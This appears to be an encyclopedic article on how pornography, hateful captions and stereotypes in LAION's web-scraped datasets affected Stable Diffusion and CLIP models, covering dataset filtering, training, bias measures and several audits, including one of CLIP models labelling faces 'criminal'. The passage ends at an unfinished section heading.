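# Stereotypes and explicit content in Stable Diffusion's training data, and their effect on generated images of under-represented groups

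## How Stable Diffusion learned from LAION's web images

Stable Diffusion is a family of computer models that turn a written description, called a prompt, into an image. Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and colleagues developed the first versions, released in 2022, and the company Stability AI published the later versions, starting with 2.0. Anyone can download the model files and run or alter them on their own computer.

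The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion captioned images that LAION, a volunteer research group, collected automatically from the web. Nobody checked the images individually, and researchers who later searched LAION's collections found pornography and demeaning captions in them. Other researchers have counted who appears when Stable Diffusion draws "a doctor" or "a person", and found some groups missing and others shown in narrow roles. How far the pornography and demeaning captions explain these results depends a good deal on the version, because the versions did not all learn from the same images.

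### From a web page to the dataset

Suppose a clinic's website shows a photograph of a woman in a white coat, with the alt-text "family doctor Leeds". The page's code contains the address of the image file and the alt-text, which is optional text that browsers show when they cannot load the image and that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors. Search engines also index alt-texts, so some site owners fill them with keywords. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008, copies the page into one of its roughly monthly snapshots, each of about 3 billion pages.

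The software described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) extracted every image address with an alt-text from such pages. It sorted the texts into English, other languages, and those with no clear language, such as product names. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images in parallel. The software then dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with duplicates and suspect files. About 50 billion pairs remained at this stage. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how such datasets filter their material, gives the same figure.

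Whether the clinic's photograph went any further depended on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its own caption get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

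$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. LAION's software computed this number for the photograph and "family doctor Leeds". For English pairs it discarded everything below 0.28, and for the rest everything below 0.26. About nine pairs in ten went. For the group's earlier and smaller dataset the cut-off was 0.3, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, chose after looking at examples.

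The filtered dataset, LAION-5B, contains 2.32 billion image-text pairs in English (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with no clear language. LAION published links to the images rather than the images themselves. Each link came with the image's alt-text, its size, the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, and an NSFW tag, which is a classifier's score for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. The classifier marked 3% of the images as explicit. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal material, but they deliberately kept offensive images and tagged them so that users could decide whether to exclude them. They also advised against using the dataset outside academic research.

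This process has two important weaknesses. The first is that alt-texts often describe their images poorly. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched their own collection for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the best match had the caption "sun snow dog", and they concede that other captions are search-engine spam or strings of keywords. The second is that CLIP's judgement of a good match depends on the data it was trained on. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI assembled about 400 million pairs by searching for texts that matched any of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs for each query. OpenAI never released that set, so the public can't inspect the images that CLIP learned from, only those that passed LAION's filter.

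### How the model learns to draw from a caption

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by cleaning up damaged ones. In each training step, the program takes a batch of images with their alt-texts from the dataset and treats every pair in the same way. It first compresses each image, because working on every pixel would take too much computing power. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, introduced this method. A 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours, about 786,000 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, about 16,000 in all. The program then adds random noise to the grid, ranging from a little to enough to erase the picture completely.

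A separate network, the text encoder, turns the alt-text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The main network receives these vectors and the noisy grid, and estimates what noise the program added. Cross-attention lets each part of the grid draw on the vectors of the words relevant to it. The program compares each estimate with the true noise, then adjusts the main network slightly to reduce the average error across the batch, and moves on to the next batch. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the university group that first released the model, reports 2,048 images per batch and hundreds of thousands of batches.

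Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, write the goal in an equivalent form, as a guess at the clean image instead of the noise. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over the dataset:

$$\lambda_\sigma\,\big\|D(x+n;\,\sigma,\,c)-x\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $n$ is the noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, $c$ is the caption, $D$ is the network's guess and $\lambda_\sigma$ is a weight that depends only on the noise level. The guess with the smallest squared error is an average, so when noise hides the whole image, the best guess for the caption "doctor" is the average of all the training images with that caption. As the noise decreases, the average narrows to the images that fit what is visible.

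To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network dozens of times, removing some of the noise each time. In theory, a well-trained model's images have the same distribution as its training data. If 30 of every 100 training images captioned "doctor" show women, about 30 of every 100 generated doctors should be women. The model learns what "doctor" means only from the images that the word accompanied, whatever the reason it accompanied them. Likewise, a word that mostly labels pornography in the training data will cause the model to generate pornography.

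Stable Diffusion's developers used a text encoder that was already trained and kept it fixed while the main network learned. The encoder gives similar vectors to "physician" and "doctor", so images captioned with one word also affect what the model generates for the other. This lets the model handle prompts that never appeared in the alt-text. However, which words the encoder treats as similar depends on its own training data. Versions 1.x use a larger CLIP model from OpenAI as the encoder, so its associations come from the same unreleased 400 million image-text pairs.

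A further step at the moment of generation pushes the result away from the plain distribution of the data. During part of the training the developers blanked out 10% of the captions, so that the network also learned to work without one. When a user enters a prompt, the program runs the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$D^{w}=(1+w)\,D(\text{with prompt})-w\,D(\text{without prompt})$$

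This is classifier-free guidance, and $w$ is its strength. Guided images look sharper and fit the prompt better, but Podell and colleagues note that they are also less diverse. An idealised example shows how this could affect images of people. If 70% of the doctor images show men, and the images as a whole are evenly split between men and women, the odds of a man are 7 to 3 without guidance. With $w=1$, the formula squares those odds to 49 to 9, or about 84% men. Real image generation follows this arithmetic only roughly, but the example shows that a model can exaggerate a skew in its data without any further prejudice in the data.

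### Which version learned from what

The developers describe each version of Stable Diffusion in a technical report or a model card, a short document that accompanies the files. CompVis's card covers versions 1.1 to 1.4, and AlphaNeural hosts a copy of the card for 1.5. The main documents for later versions are Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the XL report by Podell and colleagues, and Stability AI's cards for *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* and *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*.

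| Version | Year | Training images | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 2022 | LAION-2B-en, a high-resolution subset of LAION-5B, then subsets with high aesthetic scores | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 2022 | Subset of LAION-5B, after filters for explicit content and aesthetic score | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| XL | 2023 | "Internal dataset"; sources not disclosed | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
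| 3 Medium | 2024 | 1 billion images, partly synthetic; sources not disclosed | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G and T5-xxl |
| 3.5 Large | 2024 | Synthetic and "filtered publicly available data"; sources not disclosed | The same three as 3 Medium |

Even for the 1.x models, "trained on LAION-5B" is imprecise. The first stage ran for 237,000 steps on LAION-2B-en. At 2,048 images a step, it processed about 485 million images, so the model saw at most about a fifth of LAION-2B-en in that stage. Version 1.5 was trained for about 1.54 million steps in total, 72% of them on subsets selected by an automatic predictor of visual appeal. An audit of all of LAION-5B, or of a random sample from it, therefore describes a broader pool than the selected images used in most of the training.

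Later studies sometimes overlook that Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x differ in both text encoder and training data. For 2.x, Stability AI replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a model from OpenCLIP, open-source software that Schuhmann and colleagues had already used to train CLIP-type models on LAION's own image-text pairs. The company also trained 2.0 from scratch, using only images that LAION's classifier scored at 0.1 or lower for explicit content. Because the data and encoder changed together, a difference between images from 1.5 and 2.0 does not by itself show the filter's effect. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 isolates that effect better, because both use the same encoder. According to Microsoft Foundry's catalogue entry *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the 0.1 limit, then for 155,000 steps with a much looser limit of 0.98.

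Podell and colleagues call Stable Diffusion XL's training images an "internal dataset" and chart their heights and widths, but do not say where the images came from. The omission is odd because they criticise closed models for making biases hard to assess. They also acknowledge that large datasets can introduce "social and racial biases". The dataset may well include LAION images, but researchers who find a stereotype in XL's output cannot trace it to LAION on this evidence.

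The captions also changed in version 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on that version, reports that training on half original captions and half captions written by CogVLM, a model that describes images, raised the success rate on a test of prompt-following from 43% to 50%. The developers adopted this mix, so version 3 learned the link between words and pictures partly from another model's descriptions. They also removed sexual content, unattractive images and near-duplicates. The training method differs slightly (the network learns a straight path between noise and image), but version 3 still depends on captioned images, and *ConceptAttention* (2025) treats it as a diffusion model for convenience.

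For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion*, an academic rating of how open such models are, includes the remark "originally trained on LAION-5B" and describes the wording about data as unclear. "Originally" could refer to earlier models in the family, so the remark does not establish what 3.5 learned from. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), a catalogue entry, states that the model can generate people "with different skin tones and features" without extensive prompting, but gives no measurements to support this.

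Old versions of Stable Diffusion are still available and downloaded. CompVis's page for 1.1, the earliest release in the table, shows 69,003 downloads in a month, compared with 10,125 for 3 Medium, and Microsoft's catalogue still lists 2.1 as generally available. A reference page from VIPS, compiled in 2026, describes XL as widely used because it has so many add-on tools. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one script can fetch the same file many times, and no one can count the images that people make on their own machines. The family is now far behind in quality. LLM Reference's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* records that the model ranked 81st of 82 image models in the blind public votes that LMArena published on 26 October 2026. For scale, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week.

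### Where a stereotype can enter

The path from web page to picture has at least five places where a skew can arise or grow:

1. The web does not show people in proportion to their numbers. CompVis warned that the 1.x models learned mainly from English-language material and that "white and western cultures are often set as the default".
2. Captions add a skew of their own. If site owners write "doctor" beside a man and "female doctor" beside a woman, the bare word accompanies mostly men, even where the photographs are balanced. Some alt-texts use the names of ethnic groups to advertise pornography.
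3. Filters do not remove all groups or subjects evenly. If CLIP scores pictures of one group slightly lower, a fixed cut-off turns a small difference in scores into missing images. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that by filtering with CLIP they "also incur its flaws and model biases".
4. The text encoder brings associations from its own training data, and cleaning LAION does not touch them.
5. Guidance at the moment of generation favours what is typical for a prompt over what is merely possible.

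These factors can work in opposite directions, and counting generated images measures only their combined effect. To separate them, a researcher has to change one factor while holding the others constant, or at least compare the generated images with the training images.

### What counts as bias

Most of the tests use an under-specified prompt, which leaves out the trait being tested. For example, a test about gender might use "a photo of a nurse". People or a classifier then label the perceived gender or race of the person in each picture. These labels are judgements from appearance, because generated people have no self-reported identity.

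Representational bias means that a group's share of the images differs from a stated baseline. If $p(g)$ is the share of images that show group $g$, and $b(g)$ is the baseline, the bias is $p(g)-b(g)$. A stereotypical association means that a group makes up a larger share of the images with a particular job, trait or topic $t$ than of all images, so that $p(g\mid t)/p(g)$ is greater than 1. For example, a model could draw women in half of its pictures, and so have no representational bias against a baseline of one half, but still draw all of them in kitchens.

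How biased a set of generated images appears can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that 90% of generated nurses look like women. Women are then over-represented by 40 percentage points relative to an equal split between men and women. If women hold 85% of nursing jobs in some country, they are over-represented by only 5 points relative to that workforce. If 80% of the training images captioned "nurse" show women, the model has increased their share by 10 points, which is bias amplification.

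None of these baselines is neutral. Anyone who uses equal shares has to explain why pictures of a job should differ from its actual workforce. Employment figures describe one country in one year, but the prompt specifies neither, and the figures reflect any discrimination that shaped the workforce. Comparing generated images with the training images measures only how the model's output differs from its data, not what would be fair. It also requires access to the training images, so outside researchers can attempt it for versions 1.x and 2.x but not for XL, 3 or 3.5.

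## The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

On 20 August 2021 LAION announced its first large dataset, LAION-400M, along with a web page where anyone could search the images. Users soon complained that harmless searches brought up pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) investigated these complaints and published their audit, *Multimodal datasets*, that October.

The audit covers only the dataset and did not test an image generator. Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on the later LAION-2B-en rather than on LAION-400M. But LAION collected both datasets from Common Crawl in much the same way, and Schuhmann and colleagues describe LAION-400M as a subset of LAION-5B, so much of what the audit found was probably in the larger pool too.

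### What ordinary searches returned

Birhane and colleagues typed everyday words into the version of the search page online on 12 September. Some were words for nationalities and ethnic groups, such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman". They also tried the family words "Aunty", "Mummy", "Maa" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), as well as "big" and "small". All the searches returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Across the searches, the results included depictions of sexual violence and doctored pictures of famous women.

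A second set of searches looked for stereotypes using paired terms, such as "school girl" and "school boy" or "African" and "European", and single terms, such as "CEO" and "terrorist". Birhane and colleagues describe the results as Anglo-centric, Eurocentric and potentially white-supremacist. They show the results as screenshots and give no count of who appeared, so their description is an impression.

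The screenshots prove that the dataset contained pornographic images, but they can't show how common such images were. The search page used CLIP to turn the query into a vector, then displayed the images whose vectors were closest to it. A few dozen explicit images could therefore fill the screen even if thousands of ordinary ones were only slightly further away.

An image also did not need the word "Latina" in its caption to appear. If CLIP had learned from OpenAI's unreleased data to connect "Latina" with pornography, the search page would have returned pornography regardless of LAION's captions. There is some reason to suspect this, since Birhane and colleagues point to a unit inside one version of CLIP that responds most strongly to sexual images and phrases, which suggests that OpenAI's training images included pornography. LAION used a different version of CLIP, but OpenAI trained that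 one too.

### Counting captions instead

To find out whether the search tool was to blame, the auditors checked the dataset's own records without using the search page. They downloaded the 32 files that list the caption, link and NSFW tag of all 413,871,335 pairs, and picked out every caption that contained "Desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "Latina" or "Nun". They then counted the pairs whose caption or link also contained any of seven strings, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

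| Word in caption | Captions | With a sexual keyword in caption or link | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |

In the "Desi" row, about a third of the entries, 11,782 in all, had a sexual keyword in the caption or link. LAION's tag marked 164 of these (1.4%) as explicit. Removing everything tagged "NSFW" would have left the other 11,618. Also removing everything tagged "UNSURE" would still have left 79% of them.

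The tag missed so much partly because the software that assigned it checked only the images, not the text. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), which announced the release, explains that the software used CLIP to compare each image with a list of category words, such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If the two closest words were both sexual, the image was tagged "NSFW". If only one was, it was tagged "UNSURE", and if neither was, "UNLIKELY". An explicit photograph that CLIP placed nearest to "selfie" and "illustration" would therefore be tagged "UNLIKELY", even if its link contained the name of a pornographic site. Birhane and colleagues contrast this with Conceptual Captions, an older dataset whose makers checked both the images and the text for pornography and profanity.

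LAION tried to remove illegal material by searching captions for words about children and teenagers, but it searched only the captions of images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE", so explicit images that the tagging missed also escaped this check. In 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a version of the larger LAION-5B dataset that has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs and omits the links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

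### Under 1% of the dataset, a third of one word's captions

In his announcement, Schuhmann put the share of explicit images in LAION-400M at "less than 1%", which he thought low enough "to make this not an issue". The figure came from a manual check of 3,456 samples, of which twelve (0.35%) were explicit. The tag had caught four of the twelve and had also flagged 73 harmless images.

Schuhmann does not explain how the group chose the samples. If it chose them at random, twelve in 3,456 implies a true share between 0.2% and 0.6%, so "less than 1%" is well supported. However, 0.35% of LAION-400M is about 1.4 million images.

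The audit's 34.1% does not contradict this, because it covers only entries whose captions contain the word "Desi", about one in 12,000. Even if all 11,782 of those with a sexual keyword were pornographic, they would make up 0.003% of the dataset and less than 1% of its estimated 1.4 million explicit images. Schuhmann's figure is the chance that a random image is explicit, while the audit's is an estimate of that chance for an image whose caption contains "Desi". The audit's figure matters more for a generator, since users prompt it with particular words.

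### How far to trust the keyword count

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that matching keywords is a crude method, and it has several weaknesses. "Hot" appears in captions about curry, and "adult" in captions about clothing sizes. Their description also suggests that they accepted a keyword inside a longer word. In that case "hot" would match "hotel" and "photo", and "sex" would match "Essex". Links make this worse, because they run words together and often contain "photo". (The authors almost certainly did not match the search words so loosely. "Design" contains "desi", and captions about design would have pushed the count far above 34,516.)

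The list also omits "nude" and "xxx", though it includes the less common "xxxx". These omissions lower the count while the false matches raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A more serious problem is that the audit has no baseline. The auditors picked these three words because searches for them had repeatedly returned pornography, so they are not a representative sample of ethnic or religious terms. The auditors did not repeat the count for "French", "Latino" or "monk", or for the dataset as a whole. If false matches with "photo" affect, say, a tenth of all captions and links, most of the 16.4% for "Nun" could be noise. The figure for "Desi" is harder to explain this way, since it was twice as high with the same keyword list.

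The count is also of entries rather than distinct images, because LAION treated the same picture at two addresses as two pairs. A few websites with automatic captions could have produced thousands of entries. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful captions, cites a finding that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en, another LAION dataset, are duplicates.

The auditors did not look at the 11,782 images one by one. An entry with a sexual keyword and the tag "UNLIKELY" could be an explicit image with the wrong tag, or a harmless image whose caption happened to contain the keyword. Checking each image would have shown which it was, but such work is unpleasant, and the auditors report nausea and headaches from the searching they did do.

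For these reasons, the audit safely supports the conclusion that many LAION-400M captions paired these words with pornographic terms, and that the search tool did not create the connection. It does not establish that a third of the Desi images are pornographic. The tags for "Latina" support this conclusion. They depended on the image alone, yet 62% of the entries with a sexual keyword were tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE". The tags are not fully independent evidence, because they came from CLIP, which may itself associate Latina women with pornography. LAION's own manual check also found the tag unreliable, although the check included only twelve explicit images.

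### Why an ethnic word can lead to pornography

The most likely explanation is a difference in who writes captions and why. Most people don't add alt-text to the pictures they post. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had it. Pornographic sites add it to attract visitors from search engines. They also sort their material by ethnicity and family role, so words such as "Latina" or "mother" become advertising labels. A newspaper is more likely to caption a photograph of a Colombian judge with her name and court than with "Latina".

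Captioning habits can make explicit images far more common among images captioned with a particular word than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose, in an invented example, that a dataset has a million images, of which 3,500 (0.35%) are explicit. Ten thousand of the images show South Asian people, and 200 of those (2%) are explicit. News sites and families caption the other 9,800 with names, places and events, and use the word "Desi" for only 300 of them. Pornographic sites use it for 150 of their 200. Explicit images then make up a third of the 450 images captioned "Desi".

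A model trained on this dataset would get a third of its direct examples of "Desi" from pornography. The thousands of ordinary photographs of South Asian people would do little to offset this, because their captions don't use the word. Later researchers separately tested whether Stable Diffusion sexualises women from particular countries, using generated images.

Birhane and colleagues also assert that most images on the web with an alt-text are pornographic. They give no figure for this, and it is hard to reconcile with LAION's count of twelve in 3,456. For both to be true, LAION's filters would have had to remove nearly all of the pornography while keeping a good part of everything else. The explanation above requires only that pornographic sites use certain words much more often than other sites do.

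CLIP may have added to the imbalance when LAION used it to filter the pairs. The auditors wrote two captions for a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption that called her an astronaut had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the image, below LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3. The caption that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. This is a poor test because the second caption also describes her smile and clothes correctly, and those details may have raised its score. The auditors chose such examples to show that CLIP can score a demeaning caption higher, and they did not measure how often this happens.

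### Queer identity terms

A team at Google Research later found a similar pattern for words about sexuality. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2024) sets out a general procedure for checking how a dataset represents people, with LAION-400M as one of two trial cases. The researchers considered what a team reusing the dataset to train an image generator would find if it looked up queer identity terms.

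Díaz and colleagues improved on the keyword method in one respect, by using trained classifiers. One sorted the captions by topic, and another, similar to Google's commercial filter, detected sexual content in the images. The words that appeared most often with each identity term were mostly other identity terms, but the topics were often sexual. "Transsexual", which they call a generally derogatory term, was strongly associated with sexual topics. The most frequent topic for "heterosexuality" was "LGBT Porn", which they take as a sign that the word labels a type of pornographic video.

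The topic classifier could be partly responsible for these results. If it was trained on text in which words about sexuality mostly appear in sexual contexts, it might label a caption about a gay couple's wedding as sexual. Díaz and colleagues warn in general terms that classifiers have their own biases, but they do not report how accurate theirs were, and they call the exercise a "toy example". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people across the whole dataset, classes this work among earlier, narrower efforts.

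Díaz and colleagues estimate that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. A generator trained on the filtered data would be less likely to produce pornography in response to those terms, but it would also have far fewer examples of the people they describe. The researchers suggest adding other images of these groups to make up for the loss, and labelling sexual content instead of deleting it, so that a model can recognise it without producing it.

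### How LAION and Google responded

The auditors wanted a stricter licence for the dataset but did not ask LAION to withdraw it. Schuhmann's announcement had warned that LAION-400M was not for "real-world production or application", but LAION released its list of links and captions under a Creative Commons CC-BY 4.0 licence, which allowed anyone to use it for any purpose. The auditors argued that withdrawal achieves little, citing a study of three withdrawn image datasets that researchers went on to use hundreds of times in published work. They also praised LAION for letting outsiders see what such collections contain, since large companies keep theirs private.

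LAION accepted the criticism in part. In their 2022 paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit and write that such findings motivated them to improve the tagging. Instead of comparing images with category words, they used a dedicated classifier for sexual content, and they added a second one for other disturbing material. They still left offensive images in the dataset. The new classifier flagged 3% of LAION-5B as sexual content. The figure for the first dataset was 0.35%, but it came from people looking at images, so the difference does not show that pornography had become more common.

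The audit also influenced Google Research's assessment of Imagen, a competitor of Stable Diffusion that it developed in 2022. Imagen was trained on about 460 million image-text pairs from internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION. Its developers had filtered part of this data for pornography and toxic language. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) cites the audit's findings on LAION-400M as informing the judgement that Imagen is "not suitable for public use at this time". The project's web page, *Imagen*, gives the dataset's known content as a reason not to release the model "without further safeguards in place".

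Imagen's developers had other reasons too. They feared that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation, and their own small tests had found that it tended to generate images of people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions.

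## Hateful captions in LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B-en

The 2021 audit focused mainly on pornography in a dataset that Stable Diffusion's developers did not use. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.x, to find out whether hateful text had become more common as LAION's collection grew. Some developers held that quantity would make up for poor quality. Google's ALIGN team, which built a model similar to CLIP, had written that the scale of its data "can make up for its noise".

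### Scoring 16 million captions

The auditors drew 100,000 random entries from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and each of LAION-2B-en's 128 files, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.

They ran each caption through pysentimiento, an open-source toolkit for analysing social-media text. Its hate-speech detector, trained to recognise misogyny and racism, returns three scores between 0 and 1. The first is for hateful content, the second for whether the text targets specific people (women or immigrants, for example), and the third for aggression. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold $t$:

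$$\text{HCR}(t)=100\times\frac{\text{captions scoring above } t}{\text{all captions in the sample}}$$

In the main version of the measure, a caption counts as hateful if any of its three scores is above 0.5. By this measure, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at every other threshold the auditors tried.

### The reported 12%

Birhane and colleagues report that hateful content rose by 12.26%. Dividing 0.344 by 0.298 gives a rise of about 15%. The lower figure comes from a deliberately cautious comparison. The auditors calculated a 95% confidence interval for each rate, 0.292% to 0.304% for the smaller dataset and 0.341% to 0.347% for the larger, and then measured the distance from the top of the first to the bottom of the second:

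$$\frac{0.341-0.304}{0.304}\approx 12\%$$

A standard interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 13% to 18%, so 12% slightly understates the rise.

The rate of flagged captions was very low in both datasets, at about 3.0 per thousand in LAION-400M and 3.4 per thousand in LAION-2B-en, so the relative increase amounts to one more flagged caption in every 2,200. Across the full datasets, these rates correspond to about 1.2 million flagged pairs in LAION-400M and 8.0 million in LAION-2B-en. (The auditors put the second number at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but the top of that range looks like a slip, since 0.347% of 2.32 billion is 8.05 million.) Most of the increase in the number of flagged pairs is due to LAION-2B-en having 5.6 times as many pairs. At LAION-400M's rate it would have contained 6.9 million flagged pairs, so the higher rate accounts for about 1.1 million.

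The rate of flagged captions matters more for an image generator than their total number, because the length of training determines how many captions the model is trained on. The first training stage of Stable Diffusion 1.x used roughly 485 million captions. About 1.67 million of these would be flagged at the rate for LAION-2B-en, compared with 1.45 million at the rate for LAION-400M.

The auditors also calculated a rate for each file and compared the two sets of files. The rates of hateful text differed by less than half a caption per thousand. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 2.64, which researchers would normally call very large, but it is this high because Cohen's d divides the difference by the scatter between files, and with 100,000 captions from each file there is hardly any scatter. The result does confirm that chance did not produce the difference.

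### Why the larger dataset had a higher rate

Size alone can't explain the rise in the share of hateful captions. Collecting more pairs from the same kinds of pages in the same way would have increased the number of hateful captions but not their share, so the pairs that LAION added must have been different. If LAION-2B-en contains all of LAION-400M, about 0.354% of the added pairs have hateful captions.

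Birhane and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. One is that LAION's software drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web as the collection grew. The other is that LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, which admitted captions that match their images less well.

The threshold explanation would be easy to check, because LAION's files list the cosine similarity of every pair. A researcher could remove the pairs below 0.30 from the LAION-2B-en sample and see whether the rate falls back to 0.298%. If a third of the larger dataset lay between 0.28 and 0.30, those pairs would need a rate of about 0.44%, nearly 50% higher than the rest, to explain the increase. That is possible, since pornographic sites and clickbait often use captions that describe the image poorly, but nobody has measured the rate among those pairs.

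Two datasets, particularly ones that differ in more than size, are not enough to establish the general law suggested by the title of the team's earlier preprint, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). A better test would build several datasets of different sizes from the same crawls, using the same threshold.

### What the classifier flags

The preprint lists five captions with their scores, each above 0.5 on at least one of the three measures. Two are violent or degrading descriptions of women from pornography, with hateful scores of 0.934 and 0.983. A third is a political headline that Joe Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants" (hateful, 0.902). It is hostile to immigrants, but readers would disagree about whether it is hate speech. The other two look like plain mistakes. One is a joke begging a man to burn his trousers (aggressive, 0.517),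 and the other is a personalised T-shirt slogan that begins "shut up and be a don" (targeted, 0.559).

Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and the auditors do not report checking a larger sample by hand. They say they know of no research on how accurate pysentimiento is across varieties of English, but they note that other researchers have found such classifiers more likely to label tweets in African-American English as abusive.

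False alarms do not necessarily undermine the comparison. Suppose that half of the flagged captions in LAION-400M, or 0.149% of all its captions, are harmless, and that the classifier wrongly flags the same share of all captions in LAION-2B-en. Genuine hate would then have risen from 0.149% to 0.195%, or by about 31%, so the published increase would be too low. The comparison fails only if false alarms became more common. That could happen if LAION-2B-en contains a larger share of T-shirt shop captions and political headlines, and nobody can rule it out without a hand-checked sample.

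The published figures are also inconsistent. The auditors give 0.298% and 0.344% both as the rates for any of the three scores and as the rates for the hateful score alone. The two sets of rates could match only if almost every targeted or aggressive caption were also hateful, but neither the trousers joke nor the T-shirt slogan scores above 0.5 for hate.

The Hate Content Rate covers only text, so it includes captions attached to inoffensive images. Some of these captions remain even after the explicit images are removed. The rate also does not show which groups the captions target. Researchers can compare crime-related words across groups using the labels from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

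### Labelling photographs of faces "criminal"

The preprint also examined whether models learn worse associations from the larger dataset. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 14 CLIP-type models from the OpenCLIP project, each trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en.

They used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has photographs of 597 volunteers with neutral expressions, wearing identical grey T-shirts against a white background. The volunteers reported their own race and gender, choosing from a short list. Each model compared every photograph with eight sentences. One was "A photo of a criminal", and the others replaced "criminal" with "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" or "suspicious person". The sentence with the highest cosine similarity became the photograph's label.

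The table shows the percentage of photographs labelled "criminal", first by the model trained on LAION-400M and then by the one trained on LAION-2B-en. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have about 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
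| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

With more data, both smaller models labeled Black and Latino men "criminal" less often, while the larger model, ViT-L-14, did so far more often. The rate in ViT-L-14 rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In ViT-B-32, one of the smaller models, it fell by 20 and 47 points. The abstract gives these changes as percentages and attributes the ViT-B-32 figures to the smaller models in general.

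The abstract also states that as the data increased, non-human labels became rarer and "criminal" became more common. The detailed results only partly support this. Non-human labels were close to zero in every model, and none changed by more than two points for any group. "Criminal" rose by an average of 37.5 points in ViT-L-14, but fell by about 7 points when averaged over all three models and eight groups.

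Even in ViT-L-14, much of the rise came from a switch between two insults. A breakdown of all eight labels shows that for Black men "criminal" rose by 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" hardly changed. The model had already been giving most of these men an offensive label. For white women the change was worse in this respect, since "human being" fell by 56 points. (The breakdown does not fully match the percentages in the table. For Black women in ViT-B-16 it shows "criminal" rising by about 10 points, while the table shows a fall of 11.)

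The smaller models applied the label less often, but not necessarily more equally across groups. In ViT-B-32, the label became rarer for both Black and white men, while the gap between their rates grew from 10 points to 46.

### How much the face test can establish

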